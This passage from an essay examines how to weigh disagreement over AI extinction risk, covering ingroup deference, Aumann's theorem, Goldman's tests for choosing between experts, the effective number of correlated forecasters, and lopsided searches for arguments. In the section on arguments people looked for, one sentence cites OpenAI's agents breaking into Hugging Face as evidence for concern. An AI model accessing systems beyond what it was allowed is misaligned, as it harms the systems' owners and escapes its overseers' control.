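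Much of the book argues that some institutions predictably get things wrong because nobody inside them gains by getting things right. AI companies are a plausible example. Lewis replies that contrarians also have to identify such cases reliably, and he doesn't think Yudkowsky's circle has done so. He credits it with "one big win (re. AI), yet little else" and thinks the book's own examples are weak. In his experience, even good contrarians are like venture capitalists, who are right more often than chance but still wrong most of the time.

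Yudkowsky said that advanced AI would be important and dangerous long before most experts took the idea seriously, and he deserves more trust for that, especially on AI. But many people who put the probability at 10% also expected AI to be important and dangerous, so his early warning does little to support the much more specific claim that the probability is above 95%.

### Where a group's unusual belief came from

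In "Ingroup Deference", the economist Philip Trammell considers when members of a group like effective altruists, who often give high estimates of AI risk, should trust the group's unusual beliefs. One common defence of trusting them is that outsiders haven't studied the arguments. Trammell replies with a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people start from the same probabilities, update them perfectly on evidence, and both know all this about each other, they can't knowingly disagree. Each treats the other's opinion as evidence, even without hearing the reasons.

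Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, hasn't studied AI risk as closely as Yudkowsky has, but he knows that Yudkowsky is worried. Ignorance alone can't explain why Zuckerberg isn't worried too. He must also think that Yudkowsky started from strange assumptions or reasoned badly, and that judgment is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Trammell makes the same point about Sikh scholars, who know the arguments about Sikhism better than anyone else but shouldn't ignore that most people never found it plausible enough to look into.

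Trammell therefore recommends asking how a group came to its belief. Someone who knows that its members began with ordinary opinions and changed them because of what they learned should move towards their view, but should move away from it if they held the unusual belief from the start. In his example, half the population are sceptics, who initially give some claim a probability of 1/3, and half are enthusiasts, who initially give it 1/2. A researcher investigates the claim and ends at 1/2. She had a one in ten chance of finding evidence that would raise her probability by 1/6, a one in ten chance of finding evidence that would lower it by 1/6, and an eight in ten chance of learning nothing.

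Outsiders can't tell whether she is a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second is eight times as likely. They should raise their own probability by only

1/9 × 1/6 = 1/54,

or less than two percentage points. A friend who knows that she started as a sceptic can tell that she found something, and should raise his by the full 1/6. The two responses differ by a factor of nine, though everyone knows her final opinion.

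If we suspect that safety specialists were worried before they studied AI, it is better to find out which ones changed their minds than to discount them all. Hinton knew the field for decades before he became alarmed, so his worry is more informative than that of someone who was already afraid when they entered it. Trammell mentions Tom Davidson, who wrote a report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth and hadn't been a great believer in the idea a few years earlier. But Trammell doubts that such histories are obscure enough to explain a large and lasting disagreement, because investors have strong reasons to find out about them.

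The method depends on honest histories, and groups tend to remember their own as a series of discoveries. A reader raised a separate objection that effective altruists may have been open to science-fiction possibilities by temperament, and might deserve more trust for those instincts now that the world has come to look more like science fiction. Trammell answered that outsiders can see that record too, so anyone who gives it more weight than outsiders do needs to explain what the outsiders are missing.

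### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a layperson can choose between experts when she can't follow their reasoning. He suggested looking at how well each expert answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualified judges think of them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. He had most hope for the last test, because a layperson can see whether an eclipse happens when an expert said it would, even if she couldn't have calculated the time herself.

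These tests are of limited help with AI risk. LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, and a layperson watching them debate may only learn who debates better. The heads of AI companies have reasons to sound alarmed and reasons to sound reassuring. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament were less wrong about AI progress than the superforecasters, so their views on how soon powerful systems will arrive deserve somewhat more weight. None of these people has a track record of predicting extinction, so Goldman's best test can't settle the most important question.

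Goldman was wary of counting how many experts agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, one more follower's agreement is no extra evidence that he is right, because she would have agreed either way. Most experts aren't followers in this sense, but they read the same papers and talk to one another.

### How shared sources shrink a crowd

When errors are independent, averaging removes most of them. Lewis notes that the average of 100 guesses is typically ten times as accurate as a single guess, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Shared sources weaken this effect. Suppose n people each miss the truth by a typical amount σ, and any two of their errors have correlation r. The variance of their average, which measures how far it typically misses, is

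σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If m people had independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of people:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For the 2,778 researchers who took part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a correlation of 0.1 gives

2,778 / (1 + 2,777 × 0.1) ≈ 10.

Their average would be about three times as accurate as one researcher's answer, compared with 53 times if their errors were independent. The correlation of 0.1 is only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one, and measuring it directly would require knowing the true risk. At a correlation of 0.01, the researchers would count as about 97 independent people, and at 0.5 as two.

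As a group grows, its effective number approaches a limit of 1 / r, so asking another thousand researchers would hardly help. It might help a lot to ask a few people who learned about AI in a different way. With a correlation of 0.1, the 59 safety leaders count as about nine people, almost as many as the researchers. But safety leaders who attend the same meetings and read the same essays probably share more of their errors than researchers around the world do. If their correlation is 0.3, the 59 count as about three people.

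Deference creates some of this correlation. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and Charlie says 40%. Averaging their latest answers gives 60%, rather than the 53% their independent views would give, because it counts part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis therefore wants people to share their own impressions and keep the number they have adjusted for others' views mainly for their own use. A reader of his essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight one after another, with each person mixing her own guess with the average so far. Individual guesses were most accurate when that average counted for about 78% of each guess, but the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer.

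With an effective number, the person at 90% can estimate how far to move. Suppose she considers herself the equal of a typical researcher, and treats the researchers as ten independent people who say 10%. Her new estimate is

(1 × 90% + 10 × 10%) / 11 ≈ 17%.

If she treated them as 2,778 independent people, she would end at almost exactly 10%, and if she treated them as only two, she would end at about 37%. By the same method, the person at 0.1% would rise to about 9%. Each could resist moving this far, but would have to claim much better judgement than a typical researcher. To stay above 50%, the person at 90% would have to count herself as at least ten people.

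### Arguments that people looked for

Even after correcting for people who share sources, the sources themselves may be lopsided. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argued in a sceptical essay in January 2023 that a small, clever community had spent years looking for arguments that AI would be catastrophic, while no comparable community had worked as hard on arguments that it wouldn't be. The case for worry may therefore seem stronger to a reader only because more effort has gone into finding arguments for it.

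Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, but people have found only eight for AI risk and two against. Someone who reads those ten and weighs them fairly will conclude that the danger is serious, even though all twenty together are evenly balanced. She will have gone wrong despite judging every argument she read correctly. The same problem affects debate studies, since participants can only hear arguments that someone has found. Thousands of people can also share this error without deferring to one another.

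The best reply is that search effort matters less once an argument is public and others can attack it. A bad argument doesn't become better because its author spent years on it, and many people now have reason to look for the flaw, including AI companies, which would gain a great deal from a convincing proof that their products are safe. In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes for work that might change its views on AI risk. It gave a first prize to an essay arguing from interest rates that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI for decades. Some of the evidence for concern also comes from events, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, rather than from arguments that someone had to look for.

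The reply weakens Sempere's worry but doesn't remove it. A company often finds it easier to ignore an argument than to refute it, and a contest run by a worried funder may not attract the best critics. The worry was probably stronger before 2023, when few outsiders had looked at the subject. It also applies best to long theoretical arguments, which have many steps where an objection could remain undiscovered. The person at 90% depends on such arguments more than the person at 10% does, because a 90% estimate requires nearly every step to hold. The worry gives little support to the person at 0.1%, since she would need the undiscovered objections to be almost conclusive.

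### Beliefs and decisions

Giving up a contrarian belief doesn't always mean giving up the plan that went with it. A reader of Trammell's essay imagined a person who thinks her plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts give it a 10% chance of earning $100. If she averages the probabilities and the payoffs separately, the plan is worth 50% × $550 = $275. But the plan is worth $900 by her figures and $10 by the experts', and the average of those is $455. The first result is lower because it ignores that the plan pays more if she is right. Trammell replied that probabilities and payoffs are often linked in this way, and that people can allow for this in ordinary calculations while still deferring to experts. He seems right, but the example is a useful warning against averaging probabilities without considering how the payoffs vary with them.

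Similarly, the person at 90% may move most of the way to 10% and still support the same safety research. One of Hanania's readers thought we should respond to a 2% risk much as we would to a 17% risk, by reducing it a few orders of magnitude. Another noted that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict AI. If a forecaster gives 0.1% because she expects strict regulation, anyone who cites her number as a reason not to regulate has misread it.
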